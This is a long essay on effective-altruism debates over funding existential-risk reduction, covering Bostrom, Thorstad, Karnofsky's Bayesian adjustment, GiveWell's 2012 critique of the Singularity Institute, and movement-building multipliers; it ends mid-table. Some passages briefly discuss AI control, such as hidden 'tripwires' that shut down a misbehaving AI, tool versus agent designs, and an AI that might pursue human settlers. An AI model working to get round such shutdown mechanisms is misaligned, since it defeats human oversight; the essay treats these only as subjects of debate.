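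Bostrom reasoned that, on the person-affecting view, sudden extinction would be a disaster in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, because it would cut about forty years from the life of each person alive. Reducing existential risk would then be "a very important but not completely dominating concern", and where to give would depend on detailed calculations. At forty years per person, the hypothetical gift buys 320,000 years of life at about $31 each. Bed nets mostly save young children, who have more than forty years ahead of them, so the gift's advantage over bed nets is smaller when measured in years of life than in lives.

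Bostrom then argued that the expected gain for people alive today could still be astronomical if there is even a 1 percent chance that some of them will survive to share in a vast future, perhaps because medicine halts ageing. But this would be a reason for haste as well as safety, since the technology would have to arrive before they died. A donor who accepted the argument might fund research on ageing, or support faster technological progress even if that somewhat increased the risk. The argument also depends on whether one person's welfare can keep rising with resources, and Bostrom noted that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically happier than people of more modest means.

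Gregory Lewis, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, accepted that person-affecting views remove most of the benefit of reducing existential risk, and asked how much good it would still do for existing people. Based on the figures above, the answer appears to depend on the risk. Asteroid and pandemic projects compete with bed nets only if future generations are counted. Work on AI might compete without counting them, if the danger is as large and as cheap to reduce as Salamon believed in 2009.

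Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, argued that governments should consider spending heavily even if they count only people already alive. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than average annual output per person. Jones calculated that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. His test is much easier to pass than the one optimal philanthropists used. A project that saves lives at $1 million each is excellent value for a government that values a life at $10 million, but it costs two hundred times as much per life saved as bed nets. The size of the risk also does not determine how much of it spending would remove.

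### Bad futures and better ones

Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living. Negative utilitarians, who want above all to reduce suffering, may not agree that extinction would be a loss. Recumbent suggested they should still want humanity to survive if another civilisation would otherwise colonise the galaxy and cause more suffering. Brian Tomasik, who wrote often about the suffering of wild animals, was doubtful. He thought humans might be kinder than nature but were also more likely than many alternatives to create new minds that could suffer. Someone with his priorities has at least as much reason to care about the quality of the future as about its existence.

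Beckstead reached a related conclusion without sharing that outlook. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), he argued that the general path along which humanity's descendants develop matters most. Extinction is the most obvious way for that path to end badly, but any lasting change to it, which he called a trajectory change, has the same enormous stakes. If the future has value *F*, lowering extinction risk by one in a million is worth *F*/1,000,000, and so is a lasting improvement of one part in a million to a future that was going to happen anyway.

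Bostrom's definition of existential risk already covers drastic and permanent losses of potential, and Beckstead's argument extends to small losses and to gains. A reform of political institutions or a change in moral attitudes could qualify, and so could ordinary charity if its effects kept spreading through later generations. A donor can therefore accept the moral argument for the far future without being committed to preventing extinction. The best reason to prioritise preventing extinction is that nobody doubts its permanence, whereas few reforms have lasted even a thousand years.

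### Discounting

Economists often give future benefits less weight for each year that passes, and even a modest discount rate shrinks Bostrom's numbers. A steady population of eight billion would have about 100 million births a year if everyone lived to eighty. At a discount rate of 3 percent, all births from now on carry the weight of 3.3 billion births today, fewer than the number of people already alive. Counting these births lowers the hypothetical gift's cost per life only from $1,250 to about $885. Spreading through the galaxy does not help because, as Recumbent observed, the settled volume grows only with the cube of time even at the speed of light, so exponential discounting soon overwhelms it.

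Most philosophers in this debate rejected discounting welfare itself. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, one death today would outweigh more than two million deaths five hundred years from now, merely because it came earlier. But Shulman reported that economists such as William Nordhaus argued against counting future generations equally, because people today would then have to make very large sacrifices for them in other areas too, such as saving and investing far more, and few people accept that. Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold with "some degree" of discounting.

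A better reason to discount is that the future people may never exist. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a one in a thousand chance of extinction every year. At that rate, humanity would last about a thousand years on average, long enough for some 100 billion more births. The hypothetical gift would then cost about $100 per life instead of a tenth of a cent.

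### If the danger continues

The philosopher David Thorstad used this to object to the whole argument. People who work on existential risk tend to say the danger this century is very high, and usually take that as a reason to spend more on reducing it. Thorstad argued that if the danger stays high in later centuries too, that is a reason to value the work less.

In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has value *v*, and each brings the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

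*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20 percent per century, this comes to only 4*v*, or four centuries' worth of human life. If a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, humanity's chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting the century itself. The gain is *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*, so the risk cancels out. Eliminating all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, whether that risk was 20 percent or 2 percent, because humanity faces the same risk again in the next century.

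The model gives mixed results for the earlier examples. At 10 billion lives per century and a 20 percent risk, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives. The hypothetical gift saves 50,000 of them at $200 each, which is still much cheaper than bed nets. The pandemic programme's cost per life rises from $55, using Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives, to about $11 million. Thorstad's objection therefore removes the astronomical value from every project, but changes the ranking only of projects that relied on that value.

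Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examined why published estimates were so much higher. One mistake was to treat risk over the whole future as if it were risk in the near term. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives depends on humanity lasting ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, existential risk would have to average less than about two in a million per century. A donation that lowered risk only in this century could not secure such a future, although Bostrom's phrase "one millionth of one percentage point" makes the task sound modest.

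Another mistake was to ignore background risk, the dangers that a project leaves in place. Preventing a pandemic does not secure a billion years of life if a war or a hostile AI may end humanity in the next century. Thorstad also criticised estimates that assume future generations will be as large as their environment allows, since people may choose to have small families.

Defenders usually reply that the danger is temporary. Shulman gave GiveWell four reasons to expect this, well before Thorstad published his model:

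- Many risks come from new technologies, and there will be fewer surprises as humanity approaches the limits of what technology can do.
- Violence has declined over history and cooperation has grown.
- Settlements scattered through space would be hard to destroy all at once.
- Better surveillance or lie detection could stop rogue actors.

He expected civilisation to exist in a million years. The reasons vary in strength. Distance would protect settlers from a war on Earth, for example, but perhaps not from an AI that could follow them.

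If the danger does pass, the cost per life depends heavily on how low the risk falls. Suppose the 20 percent risk lasts two more centuries after this one and then drops to one in ten thousand per century. Humanity has a 64 percent chance of surviving those two centuries, and could then expect to last about ten thousand more centuries. The hypothetical gift would cost 16 cents per life. If the risk instead falls to 1 percent per century, a twentieth of its earlier level, the cost is about $15. Thorstad concluded that the supporters' case depends on a short period of danger followed by extreme safety, and he found the reasons offered for expecting this too weak.

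### Whether other good deeds last as well

The comparison with bed nets also relied on the assumption that only preventing extinction changes how many people live in the distant future. Alexandrie and Eden disputed this in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?* A summary of their paper, *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, begins with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everybody. For the present generation, the difference between the first two is much greater than the difference between the last two. Parfit thought the last 1 percent mattered more, because their deaths would also prevent every later generation from existing.

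But people who die young do not have children either. Alexandrie and Eden found that in standard population models, a change in the number of people today can persist indefinitely. Suppose bed nets save 8,000 people out of 8 billion, and their descendants keep the population one millionth larger permanently. The expected gain is one millionth of all future lives, the same as from the hypothetical gift, which lowers extinction risk by one in a million. At $5,000 per life, $10 million of bed nets still does only a quarter as much good as the gift, as it did when only present people counted, because including future people multiplies the value of both by the same amount.

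This depends on the extra people making a permanent difference. If the population tends towards a ceiling set by food or land, or if families have fewer children when more survive, the gap closes after a few generations and extinction is again the special case. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* instead questions whether reducing extinction risk has lasting effects. It argues that these effects would probably fade quickly, as the measurable effects of health programmes do within years or decades. The analogy is weak, because a health programme's advantage can disappear as untreated places catch up, which an extinct species cannot do. Fading is more plausible if another catastrophe would soon have ended humanity anyway, so the question again depends on Thorstad's continuing risk.

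A supporter can concede that all these objections are probably right and still rely on the chance that they are wrong. If there is a 1 percent chance that lowering the risk now would secure 10¹⁶ lives, the hypothetical gift saves a hundred million lives in expectation, at ten cents each. A supporter of bed nets can reason the same way. If there is a 1 percent chance of a future that size in which today's population changes also persist, bed nets save lives at an expected forty cents each. In both cases, almost all the value depends on a 1 percent probability that nobody has measured.

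## Whether donors should trust estimates that rest on little evidence

Karnofsky thought that donors who acted on guesses like these were making a statistical mistake. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he objected to working out a rough figure for what a dollar achieves and then treating it as the expected value, though he did not dispute that donors should aim for the most expected good. A rough estimate can mislead even if it is as likely to be too low as too high. Very effective charities are rare, so when a shaky calculation points to one, error is often the more likely explanation.

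He compared two restaurants. A new one has three reviews averaging five stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one's rating more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, gets this result by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66. Three five-star reviews then give a beer a rating of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give it 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a "prior", which is what someone believes before seeing the evidence. Revising a prior using evidence is called Bayesian reasoning.

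### Adjusting an estimate for its likely error

Charity estimates don't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky weighted them by the size of their likely error. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Suppose that the effectiveness of charities follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean *m* and variance *v*, and that errors in the estimate *x* for one charity follow a bell curve with variance *e*. The charity's adjusted value is

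(*m*/*v* + *x*/*e*) / (1/*v* + 1/*e*).

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, in which the one with the smaller variance counts for more. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the mean.)

Suppose the average charity does 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. The backers of a speculative project estimate that it does 1,000 units per dollar, but the error in their estimate has a standard deviation of 1,000, so *e* is a million. The adjusted value is (1 + 0.001) / (1 + 0.000001), or about 1.001. A better-studied charity has an estimate of 10 and an error with a standard deviation of 3, so *e* is 9 and the adjusted value is 1.9. A donor should prefer the second charity, even though its estimate is a hundredth as large.

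Karnofsky applied the same formula to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment that Yudkowsky had named. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic. However unlikely the threat, the stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying seem worthwhile. With a prior mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of size *X* whose error is also *X*, the adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1), or just under 1/*X*, so a bigger threat should count for less.

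A donor who tries to be cautious by assuming a 99.99 percent chance that the claim is worthless still values it at *X*/10,000, which keeps growing with *X*. For a claim of a million units, this donor's estimate is 100 units, while Karnofsky's is one millionth of a unit.

One of Karnofsky's real examples came from MacAskill, who had argued in 2010 that Deworm the World was worth recommending even if all its spending on advocacy was wasted. That assumption raised the estimated cost of averting a DALY from $3.40 to $4.60. A month after Karnofsky's post, GiveWell reported that spreadsheet errors had made the $3.40 figure nearly a hundred times too low.

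Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the formula. He thought that someone who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit shouldn't walk past because of a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. He also argued that if donors rewarded the highest estimate, charities would have an incentive to choose a promising field and then disclose nothing about their work. In a comment, Amodei compared calculating expected values to analysing a physical system particle by particle, which is possible in principle but, he thought, usually less reliable than using rules of thumb.

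GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, published later in 2011, extended the model to several charities at once. If errors grow in proportion to estimates, a higher estimate helps a charity up to a point and then counts against it. Independent evidence changes where that point falls. Karnofsky's formula adjusts an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 to about 0.1, but a hundred independent estimates that agree on 10 would reduce the error to 1 and raise the adjusted figure to 5.

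*Error adjusted expected value* (2011), a post on a philosophy blog, welcomed Karnofsky's argument. The blogger had long been suspicious of treating a guessed probability that some future technology will destroy the world like a well-established probability of an asteroid impact. On Karnofsky's account, people should give the asteroid estimate nearly its full weight and barely change their minds because of the guess.

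### Which prior to use

Ord replied the next day that he agreed with most of this. A person who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next, and Giving What We Can had informally lowered its estimates for the same reason since before its launch. It still quoted the raw figures because it had no others. But Ord denied that effectiveness follows a bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale. Some health programmes do harm. Others save nearly as much money as they cost, so the good these programmes do per net dollar has no clear upper limit.

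The shape of the prior can reverse the result. Karnofsky said that his analysis would carry over to a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of effectiveness follows a bell curve. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on a scale of powers of ten, the median charity does 1 unit of good per dollar and a fairly good one does 10. The speculative project's estimate is 3 on this scale, with an error of 1, so it could easily be ten times too high or too low. The formula adjusts this estimate to 1.5, or a median of about 32 units. It adjusts the better-studied charity's estimate, which is 1 with an error of 0.3, to about 8 units.

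| Prior | Estimate | Error (one standard deviation) | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 |
| Normal | 10 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Log-normal | 1,000 | a factor of 10 | median 32, mean 119 |
| Log-normal | 10 | a factor of 2 | median 8, mean 10 |

The speculative project now leads, and its lead is larger on average than at the median, because it could do far better than 32 units but not much worse than zero. With this prior, no amount of error would put the better-studied charity ahead on expected value, since even a charity that nobody has examined is worth 14 units on average. A donor who finds that absurd may conclude that the prior is too generous. If charities typically lie within a factor of 2.5 of the median, instead of a factor of 10, the better-studied charity leads again, by about 5 units to 4.

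*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), which Steven Kaas wrote and MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) paid for, is mainly about this dispute. Kaas warned that if an estimate's author has already allowed for similar doubts, a donor who applies Karnofsky's adjustment counts those doubts twice. Karnofsky replied that he had never recommended adjusting twice. Kaas thought the priors mattered more than the double counting. On the bell curve in Karnofsky's first post, a charity ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less likely than an average one.

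Shulman had pointed out that such a prior would have failed in the past. It puts the chance that a charity lies more than seven standard deviations above the median at less than one in a hundred billion, yet vaccinations in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending in rich ones. He also argued that if humanity had a good chance of a great future, something as cheap as tracking asteroids would be immensely cost-effective, so anyone who is certain that no charity can be that cost-effective must expect humanity to die out or stagnate. Karnofsky rejected this argument because he thought extinction might be unlikely anyway, or that many small actions might prevent it without any particular charity's help.

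Kaas asked how sceptical a donor would have to be to prefer bed nets. Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar was about ten thousand times better than international aid, even counting only people already alive. If her estimate was either right or worthless, aid would come out ahead only if the chance that it was right was below one in ten thousand. (Kaas thought the estimate was probably too high, though not by that much.)

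Karnofsky had already said he thought the dispute depended on whether the probability of achieving at least a given impact falls faster than the impact rises. If it falls more slowly, the largest imaginable payoffs dominate every decision, and the donor has to give the mugger the money. Kaas tried a prior in which it falls faster. Under this prior, one charity in a thousand saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The second group does a hundred times as much good but is a thousand times rarer, so it starts at a tenfold disadvantage. Kaas thought evidence could overcome such odds, just as people who meet a friend in a foreign city recognise the friend at once, even though the odds against meeting that particular friend may be billions to one.

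The analogy makes low priors less worrying because it shows that strong evidence can overcome them. A glimpse of a friend's face is billions of times more likely if the friend is there than if not. But nobody had comparably strong evidence for an existential-risk charity in 2013.

Karnofsky welcomed the essay and agreed with its title. He thought the adjustment undermined the case only for charities that relied on the size of the stakes without strong evidence that they could make a difference. He added that his prior was about how much better one action is than another when all their consequences are counted. Saving a child also has a small chance of affecting the distant future, so an existential-risk project need not be astronomically better than bed nets. Beckstead also thought the prior should include these "ripple effects".

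Kaas agreed that the long-run effects of saving lives in poor countries narrowed the gap, but argued that they were small. If a poor country of 100 million people changes the date of space settlement by a month, he calculated, saving one of its citizens changes it by about 25 milliseconds. The month was a loose assumption, and the figure covers only timing. He granted that economic growth could also make humanity safer or less safe, but thought it would be "a fairly major coincidence" if saving lives in poor countries were also the best policy for safety.

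### Tiny probabilities and huge payoffs

Karnofsky did not consider an argument a Pascal's mugging just because it involved a small probability. In August 2010 he told Beckstead that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had confidence in the figures. He was reluctant to pay when a scenario had no serious evidence behind it and he could say only that its probability was very low.

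Beckstead had defended acting on small chances with an example from voting. In some American swing states, one vote has roughly a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, but few people would call voting there a Pascal's mugging. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would save an expected 70 million of the people then alive, which he thought mattered more than a good election result. An effort with a one in ten million chance of achieving that would lower the risk by one in a billion in expectation, and he found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could do as much. He conceded that the cases differ, since millions of other people vote while very few were working on existential risk.

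He also argued that a donor can be sure that a probability exceeds some threshold without knowing the probability itself. Nobody can say how likely the copper market is to boom in thirty years, but most people would put it above one in a thousand. Karnofsky answered that he couldn't be sure the Singularity Institute's chance of success exceeded any threshold, however low. He could not bring himself to write down a low enough number, but he attributed this to a limitation of his brain and did not take it as evidence for the institute.

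Surprisingly, Yudkowsky agreed with Karnofsky about the mugger. Under Kaas's essay, he wrote that people working on existential risk should not argue from tiny probabilities, because someone who argues that way no longer has to care what the facts are. He also thought that some ways of reducing the risk had at least a moderate chance of working, and that these would always be a better use of money than those with a tiny chance. He said he would not start a long project with a one in 2,000 chance of success.

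He then went back to the recording of Salamon's 2009 talk to see whether she had relied on such odds. Her 7 percent was the chance that current work would prevent a catastrophe, not the risk of the catastrophe. She multiplied an 80 percent chance that people eventually build advanced AI, an 80 percent chance that it kills everyone if nobody takes precautions, a 40 percent chance that precautions succeed, and a 30 percent chance that current work is the reason. A 7 percent chance of success would be a reasonable gamble for an internet start-up. But another commenter objected to the last factor, because a donor would need to be 30 percent sure that humanity survives with the chosen organisation and dies without it. The result looks respectable because each of the four guesses is moderate, but none of them had much evidence behind it.

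Some philosophers avoid the mugging by putting a ceiling on how much any outcome can be worth. One of Kaas's readers gave an example in which the value of *n* good lives is 1 − 1/*n*². Ten lives are then worth 0.99, and a 90 percent chance of an unimaginably large population is worth only about 0.9, so a person with these values would choose the ten lives. Other ceilings give less extreme results. Karnofsky rejected any ceiling because he thought $100 was a fair price for a well-supported one in *N* chance of saving *N* lives, however large *N* is.

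### GiveWell and the Singularity Institute

Readers had asked GiveWell several times what it thought of the Singularity Institute, and Karnofsky first answered in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He believed that AI carried enormous risks and was sorry that so many people laughed at the subject, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments he agreed that, for someone who values total welfare, even a small reduction in existential risk could outweigh direct help to people alive today. But he saw "an enormous gulf" between that idea and a reason to fund the existing charities. He objected that the usual arguments would have sounded just as good whatever the facts, the proposals or the people involved.

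Karnofsky interviewed the staff the following February, and they described projects including a panel of experts, the "Persistent Problems Group", that would sort out the academic literature on subjects such as diet. He also put his doubts to Jaan Tallinn, the institute's donor, and they discussed "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it began to behave unexpectedly (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). Tallinn wanted more research on such tools but admitted that nobody knew when anyone would need them. Karnofsky said that this was exactly his issue, and compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

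He published his full assessment of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong in May 2012 as *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He found existential risk "a fairly promising area for philanthropy" and had put it on GiveWell Labs' agenda, but he objected to the institute's plan for AI and to the institute itself as an organisation.

The institute hoped to develop a theory of "Friendliness" that would let programmers give a superintelligent AI goals in harmony with human values. Karnofsky had three main objections to this:

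- **Friendly AI would still be extremely dangerous.** Even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent once someone switched the AI on. Experts in cryptography still find mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice, and no one could test the theory of Friendliness by experiment first.
- **An AI need not act by itself.** Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called such software a "tool", as opposed to an "agent" that carries out its own plans. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, and tools to be much safer. In his view the institute ignored this possibility and encouraged people to build agents.
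- **The scenario was too specific.** Friendliness theory would matter only if AI made a sudden leap from narrow skills to general superiority. If it advanced gradually, people would have far better tools for dealing with the problem by the time it arose. He put the chance that the institute's idea of Friendliness would turn out irrelevant or meaningless at over 90 percent.

He concluded that the institute's research would most likely have no effect and that, if it had one, it would raise the risk of extinction. He also mentioned more familiar doubts, such as whether advanced AI was close enough to worry about, but said these alone would not have deterred him.

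He based his complaints about the organisation on its record. It had published a great deal but, as far as he could see, had not clearly answered any of these objections. Its best-known backers, Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had not publicly endorsed its specific views. The staff seemed to consider themselves unusually rational without having achievements to support this, and spent most of their time on blog posts, rationality training and other work with little connection to AI. He saw the 2009 theft as a major failure of hiring or financial controls. He also wanted the institute to set goals that outsiders could check, such as developing harmless inventions that would sell.

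Karnofsky thought that withholding money from the institute would probably help its mission more than donating, because it would give the institute a reason to improve. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk use a donor-advised fund, which lets people commit money to charity now and choose the recipients later, rather than settle for the only group they knew. In a January 2014 conversation, whose transcript is on Open Philanthropy's website, he told Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky that being interested in global catastrophic risks was "the right answer". His views on AI changed later.

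### The institute's answers

Luke Muehlhauser, who had joined the staff in September 2011 and was now executive director, read a draft of the post before publication. He thought the objections were either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour. In his first comment on the post, Muehlhauser described the changes under way, including a donor database, a strategic plan and consolidated bank accounts that three or four people checked regularly. He had no previous management experience. When he telephoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

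Yudkowsky wrote that the improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser doubted this because many of them had cost very little. Yudkowsky replied that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that it had survived long enough to find Muehlhauser only because donors kept funding it. If so, the donors who ignored advice like Karnofsky's made the reforms possible, though they also funded the earlier years without reforms.

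Yudkowsky did not deny that a tool might be somewhat safer than an agent, but he argued that calling a program a tool does not make the mathematics easier, and that a mistake in a powerful program can be just as deadly whatever its designers call it. A systems administrator in the same discussion had a more practical doubt. Whenever one of his programs answered a question reliably, he soon let it act on the answer without asking him. AI companies have since done much the same.

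Muehlhauser replied in full in July 2012, answering the objections point by point and maintaining that the institute was an important target for optimal philanthropy. He cited three achievements: Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which had attracted mathematicians and computer scientists. All three had brought in supporters, but none was a result in AI safety. Karnofsky answered that an institute with such a broad mission needed stronger proof that it was good at carrying that mission out.

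### Whether to start with proven causes

In July 2013 Peter Wildeford (then Peter Hurford), the reader tempted by Salamon's figure, published *Why I'm Skeptical About Unproven Causes (And You Should Be Too)* on LessWrong. He agreed that the far future mattered most but doubted that anyone knew how to affect it reliably. Plausible social programmes often fail when researchers test them, even though their designers can watch the results. People trying to prevent extinction have to rely on guesses that nobody can check this way, so he preferred to fund GiveWell's charities and research into which other causes might work.

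Kaas's essay contains a partial answer. Most donations to medical research and political campaigns make no visible difference either, because success depends on a few discoveries or a single vote, but people don't usually think such donations foolish. Still, medicine has cured diseases before, and campaigners learn from each election. Extinction prevention has no comparable record, except perhaps in the search for asteroids. A better answer is to look for intermediate results, such as a method that works on existing software or a finding that outside experts accept. Karnofsky had asked the institute for such evidence. Beckstead's 2010 reminder that ignoring a risk is also a choice applies here, since a donor who waits for proof may wait until it is too late to act.

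Jonah Sinick worried that talking about existential risk too soon would damage the cause. He accepted that donors need not be confident of success if the expected effect is good, but thought they had to be especially vigilant in checking that an organisation was helping at all. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a LessWrong post of August 2010, he argued that strange or arrogant claims from the institute could put the public off the subject. He thought a movement that began with vaccines could earn people's trust before raising existential risk.

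One of Kaas's readers suspected that GiveWell was quietly following a strategy like this, because recommending MIRI early might have scared off mainstream donors and left less money for existential risk in the long run. The reader thought the strategy reasonable unless the danger was imminent, but pointed out that GiveWell could not admit to it without defeating its purpose. However, Karnofsky had been saying publicly since 2010 that the risks from AI deserved serious discussion. The strategy also assumes that people who join a movement to fund vaccines will later be willing to fund existential risk reduction.

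## How a larger movement was expected to raise more money for existential risk

In 2012, a donor with $1,000 to spend on preventing extinction could give it to the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, or spend it on recruiting other donors in the hope that more than $1,000 would eventually reach those organisations. Several people who worked on existential risk thought recruitment might be the better use of the money, even though most recruits would start by funding malaria nets.

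### Who expected it, and in what words

In *Optimal Philanthropy for Human Beings* (July 2011), Muehlhauser supposed that choosing an optimal charity over an average one multiplies a person's impact by 10, 100 or perhaps 1,000. He then multiplied that by the number of people the movement might persuade, from a hundred to a million. He did not claim that they would give to existential risk reduction. A reader who had asked him whether such advocacy would be more effective than direct work on existential risk added that it was hard even to know which calculations would settle the question.

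In 2012 Muehlhauser posted *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a list of strategic questions he wanted answered but left open. He asked how to attract more funding to existential risk reduction, how optimal philanthropists could get the most risk reduction for their money, and how valuable strategy research was compared with technical progress.

*How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* (November 2012) divided what supporters could do into meta-work, strategy work and direct work. Meta-work meant building up money, skills and a community. Strategy work meant finding out which interventions would help, and direct work meant carrying them out, for example through technical research or political action. It listed meta-work first and noted that such work would be useful whichever kind of direct work turned out to be best, which most researchers in the field were still unsure about.

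He was more explicit in a LessWrong discussion in 2013, where he guessed that "movement-building and learning are still the best things to do right now" to reduce the risk from AI. He credited the Centre for Effective Altruism, GiveWell and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills, with building the movement well. But he observed that GiveWell's followers tended to be less interested in existential risk.

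Bostrom gave a similar verdict in *Crucial considerations*, a talk from July 2014. He went through a list of things the world might want more or less of, judging each by its effect on existential risk. He found it very hard to say whether economic growth would help. He preferred slower progress in computer hardware, and thought that even a time-saving mailing list in Oxford's computer science department might do net harm by bringing AI forward. But faster and better growth of effective altruism looked "robustly good" to him. He deliberately set aside how much anyone could change each of these things, so a donor who agreed with him would still not know whether to spend the next dollar on the movement or on research.

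### Four ways the money could arrive

Members who joined to help the global poor might later switch to existential risk. People might take well-paid jobs to give away much of their income. Charity evaluators might steer wealthy donors towards existential risk, and researchers might find projects good enough for cautious funders to support.

MacAskill expected members to switch to existential risk. In the discussion under his November 2012 post on meta-charity, he wrote that people who start thinking about effective altruism fairly commonly come to regard it as the most important cause, or one of them. This was his impression, and others had different ones. A reader of Muehlhauser's 2011 essay suspected that "saving the world" spread because it was a superstimulus for do-gooders, an exaggerated version of what normally attracts them, and that it took resources from more useful work. A supporter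 of the cause disagreed, replying that accepting the argument had taken some effort and had meant accepting a massive problem and an unpopular view of the world. If that experience was typical, many members would never make the switch.

Muehlhauser strongly favoured earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. In *So you want to save the world*, he told readers that most of them could help best by donating, and that a "philanthropic banker" could do more good than a charity worker or a researcher. In November 2012 he wrote that many people had already chosen careers or started businesses for this purpose, but that the field needed a lot more of them. The work had to bring in money predictably, be enjoyable enough to stick with and do no great harm to others. When a reader asked why wealth was better in his hands than in someone else's, another answered that a random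 person was extremely unlikely to care as much about existential risk, an argument that holds only if the earner continues to care.

Donors with the same goal could also cancel each other out. Muehlhauser's list of possible direct work included both banning advanced AI and accelerating it, since each had advocates who thought it safer. A reader pointed out that two altruists might therefore fund opposite sides. Muehlhauser compared this to the 2004 presidential election, when he and a friend each spent hours voting for opposing candidates. The reader suggested that both donors fund strategy research instead.

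Wealthy donors mattered because the existing organisations were so small. Peter Thiel's $250,000 donation to the Singularity Institute equalled $10,000 gifts from twenty-five members. Muehlhauser thought Good Ventures (a foundation close to GiveWell) or the Gates Foundation could easily cover everything the Against Malaria Foundation needed. He suspected they held back partly because small donors would otherwise feel they had nothing left to do.

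A commenter in the 2013 discussion, who had just spent a month with effective altruists in England, reported that some donors there were considering funding bed nets for the sake of the far future. They expected their gifts to help GiveWell grow, which they thought would eventually do more for the far future, while researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere worked out what to fund to reduce the risk of extinction. The commenter thought this plan got worse every year, because each dollar became a smaller share of the money GiveWell directed to charities.

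Muehlhauser expected research to bring in large funders too. He thought the previous decade had shown that causes with strong evidence tend to get money, so the sooner researchers had such evidence about existential risk, the sooner the funders would come. Paul Christiano, who wrote about how altruists should use their money, also thought getting information faster was worth significantly more than money at that point, but he worried that there were too few suitable people to do the work. Muehlhauser replied that he knew plenty of people who could, for example, collect data on progress in AI, and that he lacked only the money to pay them.

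### MacAskill's figures

MacAskill admitted that it was awkward to ask for donations to his own organisations. He argued that Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours each had a multiplier, meaning that a dollar spent persuading people to support the best charities would move well over a dollar to those charities.

By March 2012, volunteers had put time worth $170,000 into Giving What We Can. It had moved $1.7 million to development charities that it or GiveWell ranked at the top, and members had pledged a further $68 million. That is $10 given and $400 pledged for each dollar's worth of time. MacAskill then adjusted these figures for donations that members would have made anyway, members who would drop out, and gifts to charities below the top rank. His adjusted estimate was $8 in donations already made and $130 in future donations for each dollar's worth of time, so 94 percent of the total had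 yet to be given.

MacAskill had less data on 80,000 Hours. A preliminary study in May 2012 covered 26 members, whose average pledge was $1 million. Of these, 34 percent planned to give to existential risk and 61 percent to global poverty. A quarter of all members said that 80,000 Hours had "significantly changed" their careers. When a reader asked for a multiplier, MacAskill said the early estimates were even more optimistic than those for Giving What We Can, but he wanted firmer data before publishing them.

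About one person a day was joining the movement. If each pledged $1 million, a year's recruits would pledge $365 million, about 700 times the Singularity Institute's annual spending. It seems unlikely that much of this money would have been donated.

### How much money could go elsewhere

Suppose that a meta-charity moves *m* dollars for every dollar it receives, and that a share *s* of this money reaches existential risk. A donor who values nothing else gains by funding the meta-charity if

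*m* × *s* > 1.

With a multiplier of 8, each dollar spent on growing the movement raises 8 dollars in donations, and at least 12.5 percent of that money has to go to existential risk reduction to match a direct donation to the cause. With a multiplier of 138, which counts future donations too, about 0.7 percent is enough. Both thresholds are well below 34 percent, the share of members who planned to give to the cause.

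However, the multipliers and the 34 percent come from different organisations. If Giving What We Can's members all kept to its focus on poverty, *s* was zero, and no multiplier could have made up for that. 80,000 Hours had members who favoured reducing existential risk, but it had no published multiplier. The table shows how the result for an organisation like 80,000 Hours would depend on *s*.

| Share of dollars reaching existential risk | Multiplier needed to break even | Existential-risk dollars per $1 given, at a multiplier of 8 |
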